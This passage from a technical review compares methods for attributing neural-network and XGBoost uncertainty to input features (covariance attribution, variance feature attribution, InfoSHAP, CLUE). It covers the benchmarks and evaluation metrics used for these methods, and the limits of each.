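That comparison would not detect every problem. Suppose two members are identical and both predict 3, but a sampling version of SHAP estimates their scores as (2.1, 0.9) and (1.9, 1.1). Both sets of scores add up to 3, so the matrix correctly totals zero. But each diagonal entry is 0.01, entirely because of sampling noise. Using the same random draws for every member would remove the noise in this case and should reduce it in others.

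Gradient × input and LRP also give a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. Bley and colleagues centred their tabular data, so a feature at its average value scored zero even if that value affected the members' predictions differently.

### Interactions in electricity prices

Bley and colleagues used CovLRP to study German electricity prices. They trained ten neural networks to predict the next day's 24 hourly prices from past prices, renewable production and electricity demand. To avoid the problem with zeros, they replaced each input x with four values (1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x), at least one of which is always nonzero.

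The original inputs are three series of 48 values, which form more than 10,000 distinct pairs. To make these readable, Bley and colleagues kept only pairs from the same hour and combined them into six-hour blocks. During a storm in February 2020, they found strong interactions around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. This suggested that the networks' uncertainty depended on the difference between demand and renewable production. Over the whole month, uncertainty tended to be higher when this difference was small.

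Separate scores could have shown that both inputs mattered, but not that they mattered together. Still, the result is more convincing evidence about the networks than about the market. Bley and colleagues used disagreement among the networks to represent price volatility, including in the check over the whole month, but networks can predict the same average price even when actual prices vary widely around it.

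They also measured the uncertainty of the 24 prices together by adding up the hourly variances, which ignores how errors in different hours are related. If the predictions for two hours each have a variance of 1, the variances sum to 2. But the variance of the two prices' total is 4 if the errors always move together and 0 if they always cancel. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* shows that a feature that affects only this relationship gets a score of zero when each output is explained separately. It proposes Shapley values for the joint entropy of all the outputs to include such effects.

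### What the method requires

The covariance method has fewer requirements than CLUE or the path method of Perez and colleagues, because it reuses ordinary attributions and needs neither a generative model nor a search. It needs one ordinary explanation per ensemble member, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of members. The method is still not general-purpose, because it needs an ensemble, and CovGI and CovLRP also need access to the network's internals.

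Training several full networks takes a lot of compute, but other ways of forming an ensemble take less. Bley and colleagues also tested the method on random passes through a single network. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) describes another option, where the members share one network and differ only in their final layer. These members can end up making nearly the same predictions, so the paper adds a training penalty that keeps them different. This recovers much of the diversity of a full ensemble. But an explanation based on these members can reflect only disagreement in the final layer, not uncertainty about the features the shared network has learned.

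The method also does not explain aleatoric uncertainty, because it explains only the disagreement between the members' predictions. Bley and colleagues leave directly predicted uncertainty to future work, but variance feature attribution already explains it. If each member also predicts a noise variance, a user could apply variance feature attribution to each variance and average the scores.

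## Experiments in which the source of uncertainty is known

In most real datasets, nobody knows which features make the outcome noisy, so there is nothing to check an uncertainty attribution against. Researchers can create a known answer by adding the noise themselves. If they make the outcome noisier whenever a certain feature is large, a good explanation of the model's uncertainty should identify that feature.

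Iversen and colleagues compared their own method, variance feature attribution, with InfoSHAP and CLUE on data with planted noise. Their benchmark consists of a generated table, three real tables with added noise, and a set of images. They report that their models were well calibrated and predicted the size of their own errors, so a poor result is more likely to come from the explainer than from the uncertainty estimate.

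### Five noise features among 75

The generated table has 75 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution. Seventy of them determine the mean of the outcome, and the other five, u₁ to u₅, determine only its noise. The training set contains 32,000 cases and the test set 1,500. In the simple version, the standard deviation of the noise is |u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅|. In the complex version, it is the absolute value of a 21-term polynomial that also includes squares and products of the five features, so the effect of one noise feature depends on the others.

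Two measures show how well an explanation recovers the noise features. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the noise features that appear among the five highest-scoring features. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that the noise features receive. For example, an explanation with four noise features in its top five and 6 of 10 units of score on the noise features has a rank accuracy of 0.8 and a mass accuracy of 0.6. The table shows averages over individual test cases.

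| Method | Rank accuracy, simple noise | Rank accuracy, complex noise | Mass accuracy, simple noise | Mass accuracy, complex noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance attribution with SHAP | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Variance attribution with integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Variance attribution with LRP | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
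| CLUE | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A random ranking would have a rank accuracy of 5/75, or 0.07, so CLUE did no better than chance. Variance attribution with SHAP was clearly the best. But the other two versions of variance attribution found fewer noise features than InfoSHAP when the noise was complex.

Even a correct explanation can score below 1, because a noise feature does not matter equally in every case. Suppose the noise is simple and the five noise features have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives a variance of 16. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros scores them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0. The last one ties with the 70 irrelevant features, and a small error in the network can push one of those above it. The Shapley values are 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, because the average variance is 5 and a value of 0 makes this case less noisy, so the fifth feature still stands out. Some of SHAP's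 lead may therefore come from its reference point rather than from a more faithful account of the network.

### Uncertain, typical and certain cases

A method that misses some noise features in individual cases may still find them on average. Iversen and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute scores over groups of 200 cases and computed the same two measures for the averages. All three versions of variance attribution had a rank accuracy of at least 0.97, whether the cases were the most uncertain in the test set, the least uncertain or randomly selected. InfoSHAP scored between 0.55 and 0.60, so it typically found three of the five noise features.

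CLUE had a rank accuracy of 0.85 on the 200 most uncertain cases, but only 0.05 on random cases and 0.02 on the least uncertain. This is largely because CLUE looks for changes that make the model more certain, and if the model is already certain, the best change is none. Any changes it still makes probably come from the VAE's imperfect reconstruction. The 0.85 is the fairer figure because Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE only on roughly the 20% most uncertain cases in each dataset.

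Even on those cases, CLUE's mass accuracy was 0.08, barely above the 0.07 that equal scores for all 75 features would give. The noise features changed slightly more than the rest, but this difference was visible only after averaging over 200 cases and would be hard for a user to see in a single explanation. By contrast, variance attribution with SHAP gave the noise features 54% of the total score.

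Integrated gradients also had trouble with low-uncertainty cases. Its mass accuracy fell from 0.51 on the most uncertain cases to 0.19 on the least uncertain, while SHAP's rose from 0.54 to 0.62. The reference point is probably the reason here too, because a case with little noise barely differs from a baseline of zeros but clearly differs from the average.

### Real features with added noise

Independent features are unusual in practice, and they put CLUE at a disadvantage. With 75 unrelated features, its VAE has no structure to learn, and if it compresses them anyway, it will reconstruct all of them about equally badly. That would spread CLUE's scores evenly across the features, as in the results above.

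Iversen and colleagues therefore also added five noise features to three real datasets: 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements, 13,750 aircraft-control records (Ailerons) with 40 features, and 21,790 law students (LSAT) with four. The original features keep their natural relationships, but the added ones do not depend on them. For the complex noise, they copied every training case 50 times, then drew new noise features and new noise for each copy. The copying turned about 1,100 training wines into about 56,000. The table gives the rank accuracy for individual cases.

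| Method | Wine, simple | Wine, complex | Ailerons, simple | Ailerons, complex | LSAT, simple | LSAT, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance attribution with SHAP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Variance attribution with integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Variance attribution with LRP | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
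| CLUE | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Chance levels are higher in these tables because they have fewer features. A random ranking would score 0.31 on wine and 0.11 on Ailerons. On LSAT it would score up to 0.56, depending on how the categorical features are counted, so CLUE's results there may be no better than chance. On Ailerons, CLUE clearly found noise features, which supports the suspicion that the fully independent table was an unfair test of it, but it still found far fewer than SHAP.

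InfoSHAP tied with SHAP on Ailerons and LSAT when the noise was complex, likely because of the extra training data. Complex noise lowered InfoSHAP's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.49 on the generated table, which stayed the same size, but its accuracy rose on wine and Ailerons, where the training set also grew fiftyfold. More cases help InfoSHAP's second model a lot because its target is so noisy. A team with 1,100 real wines cannot get this benefit by copying them, because each copy would contain the same noise as the original. The columns with simple noise are therefore the better guide for small datasets.

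### Perturbing the features that a method ranks highest

The benchmark also includes a faithfulness test that does not require planted noise. The test first computes the rank correlation between the predicted variances and the squared errors, which should be positive if the uncertainty estimates are good. It then adds random noise to the three features with the highest average scores, recomputes the variances and measures how far the correlation falls. For example, if it falls from 0.40 to 0.24, the result is −0.16. If a method picked unimportant features, the correlation would stay almost unchanged.

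On the generated table, the three versions of variance attribution lowered the correlation by 0.15 to 0.17, InfoSHAP by 0.08 and CLUE by 0.01. On the original Ailerons data, SHAP lowered it by 0.17, integrated gradients by 0.14, InfoSHAP by 0.10, LRP by 0.08 and CLUE by 0.03. On red wine, every method's result was within 0.004 of zero, which Iversen and colleagues attribute to the small number of wines. If the network has not learned what makes wine ratings noisy, its variances are only weakly related to its errors to begin with, so perturbing even the right features has little effect. The red wine result gives no reason to prefer one explainer over another, but it is a reason for caution when explaining uncertainty with so few data.

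They suggest using this test on validation data to choose an explainer, but on the generated table it would not have identified the best one. Integrated gradients did marginally better than SHAP in the test (−0.167 against −0.158), although SHAP found more of the noise features in individual cases under both noise rules. The test perturbs the same three features in every case, so it checks a method's overall ranking of features and cannot detect mistakes about a single prediction.

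The robustness test measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For each of 200 test cases, Iversen and colleagues made 100 small changes to the input, divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and kept the largest ratio. For LSAT, whose categories cannot change by small amounts, they compared neighbouring cases instead. Variance attribution with SHAP and with integrated gradients was generally the most stable, while LRP, InfoSHAP and CLUE were less stable. The order differed between datasets.

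These ratios are hard to compare across methods, because doubling every score doubles the ratio and the methods report scores in different units. Variance attribution divides up a variance, InfoSHAP divides up the logarithm of a squared error, and CLUE divides up a distance between inputs. An unstable explanation can also be faithful to the model. InfoSHAP explained a model made of decision trees, whose output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, so a correct explanation has to jump there too.

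### Two digits in one image

For the image test, Iversen and colleagues created MNIST+U, a set of 500,000 images that each show two handwritten digits in different corners, one white and one grey. Each image's outcome is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is the white digit and whose standard deviation is the grey digit. An explanation of the variance should therefore highlight only the grey digit.

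| Method | Share of relevance on the grey (noise) digit | Share on the white (mean) digit |
|---|---|---|
| Variance attribution with LRP | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Variance attribution with SHAP | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| CLUE | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Variance attribution with integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.62 |

LRP was almost perfect, while integrated gradients put most of the relevance on the wrong digit. Both explain the variance output of the same kind of network, and their results on the generated table had been nearly identical. SHAP, which had clearly done best on tables, only matched InfoSHAP here. The quality of a variance explanation therefore depends heavily on the explainer, and the wrong choice may do worse than CLUE.

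Iversen and colleagues relate the failure of integrated gradients to earlier findings that, on images, it tends to highlight scattered pixels instead of the patterns behind a prediction. Brightness may also contribute, because integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a white pixel gets a higher score than a grey one with the same average gradient, which favours the digit that should be ignored.

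The network's separate layers for the mean and the variance also made the task easier than it might be in practice. When a variance output is added to an existing model, the mean and the variance share layers, so information about the white digit can reach the variance output more easily. The MNIST+U results don't show whether LRP would separate the digits as well with shared layers.

### How the design favours the winner

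Every planted source in the benchmark produces Gaussian noise, which is exactly what variance feature attribution assumes. The noise added to the real tables and the images is Gaussian too. Real outcomes often include a few very large errors, and InfoSHAP might cope better with these, though the accuracy tests do not measure this. An error ten times the usual size counts 100 times as much in the Gaussian loss, but it adds only 4.6 to the target of InfoSHAP's second model, which predicts the logarithm of the squared error. The best evidence on other kinds of noise is the perturbation test on the unaltered Ailerons data, where variance attribution still did better than InfoSHAP with two of its three explainers.

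The comparison with InfoSHAP also changes both the explanation method and the model. On the tabular data, variance attribution explained a neural network, whereas InfoSHAP used XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees. The complex noise rule is a smooth polynomial with many products, which a neural network may learn better. InfoSHAP does not require trees, so a cleaner experiment would use the same kind of network for both methods. The benchmark is useful for choosing between the complete pipelines as published, but it does not show that explaining a variance output is inherently better than explaining a model of the errors.

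### InfoSHAP with fewer distractions

Watson and colleagues tested InfoSHAP on an easier problem, also with XGBoost, and it separated the noise features cleanly. They generated ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the noise depends on the first five through

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

plus a little random variation, with the result rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The mean of the outcome depends on the other five features through the same formula.

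With 2,000 training cases, the Shapley values for the variance model were much larger for features 1 to 5 than for features 6 to 10. The middle 90% of the values ran from −0.48 to 1.03 for feature 4 and from −0.23 to 0.30 for feature 3, which had the narrowest range of the first five. For features 6 to 10, every range fell between −0.05 and 0.13. The values are in natural logarithms, so a value of 1.03 multiplies the expected squared error by 2.8, while 0.13 multiplies it by only 1.14.

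Feature 9 had the highest upper limit among the irrelevant features, 0.13, and the widest range of scores in the model of the mean. The first model may have fitted feature 9's effect imperfectly, leaving errors that the second model treated as noise.

InfoSHAP found all five noise features among ten in one experiment, but usually only three among the 75 features in Iversen and colleagues' experiment, even though the latter had 16 times as many training cases. Both experiments used XGBoost, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the difference. The number of irrelevant features and the more complicated noise rule must also matter.

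In a second version, Watson and colleagues used 5,000 training cases and deleted up to half of the feature values at random. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the absolute Shapley values ranked the noise features above the others. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen noise feature outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one. With half of the values missing, the area was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

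A method can identify the right features but give them scores of the wrong size. Watson and colleagues checked the size in a simulation with four features, where a formula gives the true Shapley values. The logarithm of the noise variance was a sum of the four features, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. When the features are independent, the entropy score of a feature is half its value times its coefficient, so a feature with the value 2 and a coefficient of 1 should score 1 in natural-log units. Most of the sampling methods they compared came closer to the true values as the data grew. Watson and colleagues describe estimating these values for uncertainty as strictly harder than computing Shapley values for a prediction, because it requires estimating the variance from the errors of a model that is itself an estimate.

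### CLUE judged by the uncertainty it removes

The benchmark of Iversen and colleagues treats the size of each change that CLUE makes as a score for that feature. Antorán and colleagues designed a test that fits CLUE's purpose better, because it checks whether the altered input really is less uncertain. They trained a generative model on a real dataset, including its outcomes, and treated this generator as the truth. They then trained both the Bayesian network and CLUE's VAE on artificial data sampled from it. CLUE produced counterfactuals for uncertain artificial cases, and the generator supplied the true uncertainty of the outcome for each one.

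The test can expose a change that only exploits a weakness in the Bayesian network, because such a change lowers the network's entropy but not the generator's. This works for aleatoric uncertainty but not for epistemic uncertainty, which is a property of the network, so the generator cannot provide a true value for it. For epistemic uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues instead measured how much the network's error fell between the original input and the counterfactual.

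The experiments compared CLUE with a single gradient step and with U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with values from a generative model and leaves the others unchanged. The score combines the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On MNIST, CLUE scored 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, U-FIDO 0.50 and the gradient step 0.68. On the smaller tabular datasets, CLUE often scored worse than the alternatives. The gradient step beat it for aleatoric uncertainty on wine (0.03 against 0.14) and on COMPAS (0.13 against 0.18), and U-FIDO beat it for both kinds of uncertainty on LSAT, which has only four features.

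CLUE did better when the score measured how plausible the counterfactual was instead of the size of the change. Antorán and colleagues count eight wins for CLUE in ten comparisons, but the values in their table show six wins and a tie.

This test has its own bias towards CLUE. The generator is a type of VAE, so the artificial data have the sort of structure that CLUE's VAE can learn. Antorán and colleagues reply that VAEs are flexible enough for this to matter little, that U-FIDO would benefit equally, and that the true uncertainty depends only on how outcomes follow from inputs, which CLUE's VAE does not model. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with U-FIDO, but not of the comparison with the gradient step, which uses no generative model and so gets no such benefit. They got similar results on real data, though there the true uncertainty was not known. Because the test leaves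 out SHAP, it does not show whether CLUE beats the simple approach even in this setting.

The two evaluations suggest that CLUE's performance depends less on the number of features than on whether they are related strongly enough for a VAE to compress them. CLUE did best on MNIST, whose 784 pixels are highly correlated, and worst on 75 unrelated features.

### Planting a shift instead of noise

Iversen and colleagues planted only aleatoric sources of uncertainty, so their results do not show how well simple methods explain epistemic uncertainty. Bley and colleagues report that their covariance method was substantially more faithful than ordinary explainers applied directly to an ensemble's variance, so simple and specialised methods may well rank differently for epistemic uncertainty. Iversen and colleagues do not study shifts in the data, for which they cite Brown and Talbert's *Using Explainable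 AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty* (2022).

Watson and colleagues tested such shifts by altering one feature after training. They took four standard datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals (Ionosphere) and sonar signals, and trained an XGBoost classifier on 80% of each. They then added a small amount of Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature in the remaining 20%, and compared the Shapley values for the classifier's entropy before and after the change. In all four datasets, the altered feature had large Shapley values after the change. The feature's noisy values rarely fell outside the range of the training data, so a simple check for extreme values would have missed most of them.

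Some of those large scores were negative, which means the altered value made the classifier more certain. A team that explains only its most uncertain predictions would miss these cases. The experiment is also a limited test of the method because it alters only one feature per dataset, presents the results as plots without an accuracy figure, and includes no competing explainer. A feature that the classifier relies on heavily can have large entropy scores even without a shift, so a harder test would alter each feature in turn and count how often that feature's scores grew the most.

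## Quality metrics when the source of uncertainty is unknown

Without planted noise, researchers check whether an uncertainty attribution has properties a good explanation should have. In the most common tests, they remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the uncertainty estimate falls.

### Removing the highest-scoring features

For tabular data, this test is called feature flipping. Bley and colleagues replace a case's features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recompute the ensemble's variance after each replacement. The score is the area under the variance curve, and lower is better. Suppose a case has three features. If replacing them in one order cuts the variance to 40%, 20% and then 10% of its original value, the average is 0.23. If another order replaces the important feature later and cuts the variance to 90%, 70% and then 10%, the average is 0.57.

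The experiments used seven regression datasets, with scores averaged over the 100 most uncertain test cases in each. The uncertainty estimate came from either ten separate networks or ten passes through one network with dropout, which randomly switches off some units in each pass.

| Method | Ten networks | Ten dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal scores | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
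| CovGI, diagonal scores | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × input of the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Gradient of the variance alone | 0.482 | 0.510 |

With ten networks, using covariances improved LRP's score by 7% and gradient × input's by 14%. The choice of attribution technique mattered about as much, since LRP applied directly to the variance scored slightly better than CovGI. Sampled Shapley values, the only model-agnostic method in the table, scored 13% worse than CovLRP with ten networks and 24% worse with dropout, although with ten networks they beat every other method on one dataset, kin8nm.

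The comparison does not include a random ranking, so it's unclear how much of the fall in variance was due to the explanations. The test cases were the most uncertain ones, and replacing almost any of their features with more typical values may make them less unusual.

### Blurring pixels

Perez and colleagues use two similar tests for images. In the first, they blur the pixels that contribute most to the entropy and record the largest percentage reduction in entropy reached so far. In the second, they start from a fully blurred image, restore the pixels that lower the entropy most, and measure how quickly the entropy falls as the image regains detail, as measured by compressed file size.

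At the 5% point of the first test on MNIST, the average reduction in entropy was 51% for integrated gradients, 32% for SHAP, 29% for CLUE and 2% for LIME. Using a realistic, confidently classified image as the baseline increased the reduction to 68% for SHAP and to 87% for integrated gradients, the latter about the same as for Perez and colleagues' full method.

But the same change of baseline lowered SHAP's score on the second test, where higher is better, from 0.994 to 0.985 on MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.839 on small images of clothing. The new baseline therefore improved SHAP according to the first test but not the second. Plain SHAP's 0.900 on the clothing images was also close to the full method's 0.920, although plain SHAP was far behind on the first test (22% against 39%).

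The results also depend on the strength of the blur. Perez and colleagues chose the weakest blur that made the model as uncertain as possible about a fully blurred image. A much stronger blur produced images unlike the training data and worsened every method's score.

### How removing a feature can add uncertainty

Blurring a whole image makes the model more uncertain, so blurring a few pixels may also do so, even if the explanation identified the right ones. The first blurring test partly hides this effect because it keeps the best result so far. If the entropy falls to 60% of its original value and then rises to 110%, the test still records a 40% reduction.

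Schiller and colleagues point out that a replacement value can also move the input outside the training data, which adds epistemic uncertainty. Bley and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing each replacement from an estimated distribution conditioned on the remaining features. Their test therefore needs a model of the data, even when the explanation method does not.

Even replacing a feature with a realistic value can raise the variance. In the earlier ensemble with weights (2, −1) and (−2, 1), both members predict 0 at the input (1, 2). Replacing feature 1 with its average of 0 changes the predictions to −2 and 2, so the variance rises from 0 to 4. The members did disagree about feature 1, but that disagreement was cancelling their disagreement about feature 2.

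### Eight metrics for covariance-based attributions

In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues combined feature flipping with seven other metrics to test the diagonal scores of the covariance method. They computed the scores across many passes through one network, using either Monte Carlo dropout or Monte Carlo dropconnect, which randomly removes connections instead of units.

Schiller and colleagues used Wine Quality, a table with 11 chemical measurements per wine, and MNIST. For each dataset, they trained models on five different splits of the data and evaluated 100 randomly chosen test cases per split. For wine, they compared integrated gradients, gradient × input, LRP, a sampling version of SHAP, and LIME. They included SHAP and LIME, whose sampling noise violates the method's conditions, to see whether the metrics would detect the problem.

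Two of the metrics measure repeatability, which is how similar an attribution stays when it is recomputed with different random seeds. One uses cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of scores, and the other uses rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features.

Relative input stability resembles the robustness test of Iversen and colleagues, but it compares relative changes in the scores and the input instead of absolute ones. It takes the largest ratio among 50 altered inputs, excluding those whose variance changed by 0.05 or more, and a lower value is better.

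Complexity measures how widely an attribution's scores are spread across features. It is the entropy of the absolute scores after they are rescaled to sum to 1. For 11 features, it ranges from 0, when only one feature has a nonzero score, to ln 11 (about 2.40), when all the absolute scores are equal.

Relative rank improvement checks whether an unusual feature value attracts a higher score. For wine, Schiller and colleagues moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean and calculated

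(old rank − new rank) / old rank

A feature that moves from fourth place to first scores 0.75.

Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares an attribution with a mathematical approximation of what dropout should produce. If dropout drops a unit with activation a with probability p, the variance of the unit's output is p(1 − p)a². For a = 3 and p = 0.1, that is 0.81. If a feature's score changes by 2 when the activation changes by 1, this unit adds 2² × 0.81 = 3.24 to the feature's expected variance. The approximation sums these contributions over all the units. The metric then compares the result with the attribution, again by cosine similarity and rank correlation.

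The table shows the results for wine with dropout.

| Metric | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
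| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

SHAP's complexity was 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.40, which means it gave every feature almost the same score. This explains why its two repeatability scores seem to conflict. Two lists of nearly equal positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even if their small differences put the features in completely different orders. The rank correlation of 0.005 shows that SHAP's order was essentially random.

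SHAP's flipping score is therefore roughly what a random order would achieve. The best method's score was only 9% lower, so feature flipping barely separated stable rankings from a random one. The scores are also above 1, so if the original variance counts as 1, replacing features raised the uncertainty on average. One likely reason is that Schiller and colleagues tested randomly chosen cases, while Bley and colleagues tested the most uncertain ones, whose variance could fall further.

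Relative input stability failed to detect the problem with SHAP and ranked it first. The metric divides each change by the original score, so a tiny change in a score near zero can produce a very large value. SHAP's flat attributions had few such scores. Schiller and colleagues also found that a few extreme cases dominated the averages, so the average is a poor summary of this metric.

With 11 features altered in turn, the average rank improvement score would be 0.73 if the altered feature always moved to first place, −2.02 if it always fell to last, and −0.65 if the orders were random. The two gradient methods and LRP were thus almost perfect, SHAP was close to random, and LIME nearly always put the altered feature last. However, the test gives the gradient methods an advantage because they multiply a feature's effect by its value or its distance from a baseline, and the test makes the altered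 feature's value unusually large.

### Dropconnect and MNIST

Dropconnect gave similar repeatability on wine and better flipping scores, from 0.891 for integrated gradients to 0.947 for LIME. Conveyance similarity was almost perfect for LRP and the two gradient methods, with rank correlations of 0.976 for LRP and at least 0.98 for the other two. But Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer, whereas they applied dropout to all the fully connected layers. The wine prediction is linear in the last layer's weights, so the approximation should be very accurate there. The high scores may therefore be weak evidence about dropconnect in general.

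On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues replaced SHAP and LIME with GradientSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP, because purely perturbation-based methods took too much computation. All four methods had a rank repeatability of 1.000, and with dropout their flipping scores differed by only 0.004. They could not tell whether the attributions were really that repeatable or the metrics were too insensitive for images with hundreds of pixels.

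Relative rank improvement was negative for every method on MNIST, where the test inverted the colours of random patches. This could happen even if most of the altered pixels gained importance, because a few large falls in rank can outweigh many rises. A pixel that falls from 10th place to 100th scores −9, while one that rises from 100th to 10th scores only 0.9.

### How far the metrics agree

Schiller and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves. For each metric, they checked whether cases that scored well with one attribution method also scored well with another. The average correlation was below 0.5 in 12 of the 16 combinations of metric and dataset. They do not consider this a failure in itself, because different methods may explain different cases well.

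A metric is more useful for choosing a method if it ranks the methods in the same order from case to case. The rank version of conveyance similarity was fairly consistent, with average correlations of 0.86 on wine and 0.85 on MNIST. Feature flipping scored 0.85 on wine but only 0.26 on MNIST, and relative input stability scored 0.14 and 0.28. A consistent metric can still be invalid, since it can rank the wrong method first in every case.

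Relative rank improvement and conveyance similarity provide the most direct evidence of disagreement. Both are supposed to measure whether explanations attribute uncertainty to the right features, but the correlations between them ranged from −0.11 to 0.09 on the wine dataset and were near zero on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two metrics capture different aspects of quality, but one of them may also be a poor measure.

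The experiments are meant to illustrate the framework, not to support conclusions about other data. They cover two datasets and one way of constructing uncertainty attributions, and do not systematically examine how the results depend on choices such as the replacement values. Conveyance similarity is also specific to the covariance method, so it cannot evaluate variance feature attribution or SHAP applied to an entropy.

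### Why SHAP did well in one study and badly in another

SHAP performed worst or nearly worst on most of these wine metrics, but it was the best explainer on tabular datasets, including one about wine, in Iversen and colleagues' benchmark. Iversen and colleagues used SHAP to explain one fixed function, the network's variance output, while Schiller and colleagues used it to explain many randomly altered versions of a network and reported how much the explanations varied.

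If a sampling version of SHAP explains a fixed variance output, sampling noise makes each score slightly too high or too low. A feature with a true score of 8 might get 7.6 in one run and 8.3 in the next, but it still ranks above a feature with a true score of 1. Drawing more samples brings both scores closer to their true values.

In the covariance method, the sampling noise adds to the variance that the method reports. If the noise is independent of the network's variation,

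reported variance = variance due to the network + variance due to sampling

Suppose the network's variation contributes 0.01 for one feature and 0.04 for another, and sampling contributes 0.50 for each. The reported values are then 0.51 and 0.54, although the second feature's real contribution is four times as large. With 50 passes, an estimated variance is typically off by about 20%, or 0.10 here, so the order of the two features is close to random. This would produce the nearly equal scores and almost unrepeatable ranking in the table.

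More passes through the network would make the estimates of 0.51 and 0.54 more precise but would not remove the sampling variance of 0.50. Drawing 100 times as many samples for each explanation would cut that variance to about 0.005 and make the difference visible again. An exact version of SHAP, where one is available, would have no sampling variance.

Experiments by Bley and colleagues, who applied sampled Shapley values directly to the variance, support this explanation. On Wine Quality, the method ranked fifth of nine with ten networks, just ahead of integrated gradients. It ranked eighth with dropout, so it can still be less faithful than specialised methods. But the near-random ranking that Schiller and colleagues found does not show that SHAP fails on uncertainty in general.

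### Explanations for uncertain cases

Users are most likely to want an explanation of uncertainty when the model is very uncertain, but that may be when explanations are least reliable. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied this for explanations of predictions. They divided the test cases of three tabular datasets into thirds by epistemic uncertainty, added a little noise to the inputs and compared SHAP's feature rankings before and after. The rankings were most stable in the least uncertain third and much less stable in the most uncertain third.

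They also tested explaining only the more certain half of the cases. For a random forest, the average rank correlation between the explanations with and without noise rose from 0.74 to 0.78 on wine, from 0.82 to 0.94 on a dataset of dry beans, and from 0.88 to 0.97 on one of rice grains. This test mixed ten noise levels and measured uncertainty after adding the noise, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the most heavily altered inputs.

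The pattern did not hold for LIME explanations of a neural network on the wine dataset, where leaving out the more uncertain half of cases lowered average stability from 0.75 to 0.73. Mikriukov and colleagues note that uncertainty is a weak guide to stability when it varies little between cases, as it did on this dataset.

They also conclude that explanations of uncertain cases are less faithful, because removing the top-ranked features changed those predictions less. This is weaker evidence because they measured the change in log-odds, which is 4.6 for a prediction of 99% but only 0.2 for a prediction of 55%. If removing the important features brings both predictions close to 50%, the first changes much more, even if both explanations are correct. Their other test, in which they added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the models, is more persuasive. Those columns received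 a larger share of the total score in explanations of uncertain cases.

Aleatoric uncertainty may matter too. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* compared it with the instability of SHAP explanations on ten datasets. With one uncertainty measure, the correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.68 and was positive on seven of the ten. After leaving out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the correlation was positive on nine. The paper recommends rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, but it supports this with two examples, not a measured link between epistemic uncertainty and stability.

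*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a very uncertain prediction can give users false confidence in it. Withholding that explanation may therefore be sensible, but doing the same with explanations of uncertainty would leave out the cases that need them most. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest using a more thorough explanation method for uncertain cases, which suits explanations of uncertainty better than withholding them. Extra computation can reduce sampling noise, but it cannot stabilise an explanation if the model's output changes sharply with small changes in the input.

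These findings concern explanations of predictions, and uncertainty attributions may behave differently. Still, if a tiny change in a patient's blood pressure reorders an uncertainty attribution, a doctor can't rely on it. A team can check for this by adding a little noise to the cases where the model is most uncertain and recomputing the attributions. If the top features keep changing, it is safer to report only that the model is uncertain and, if the epistemic part is high, that it probably lacks training data for such cases.

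## What users and practitioners have gained

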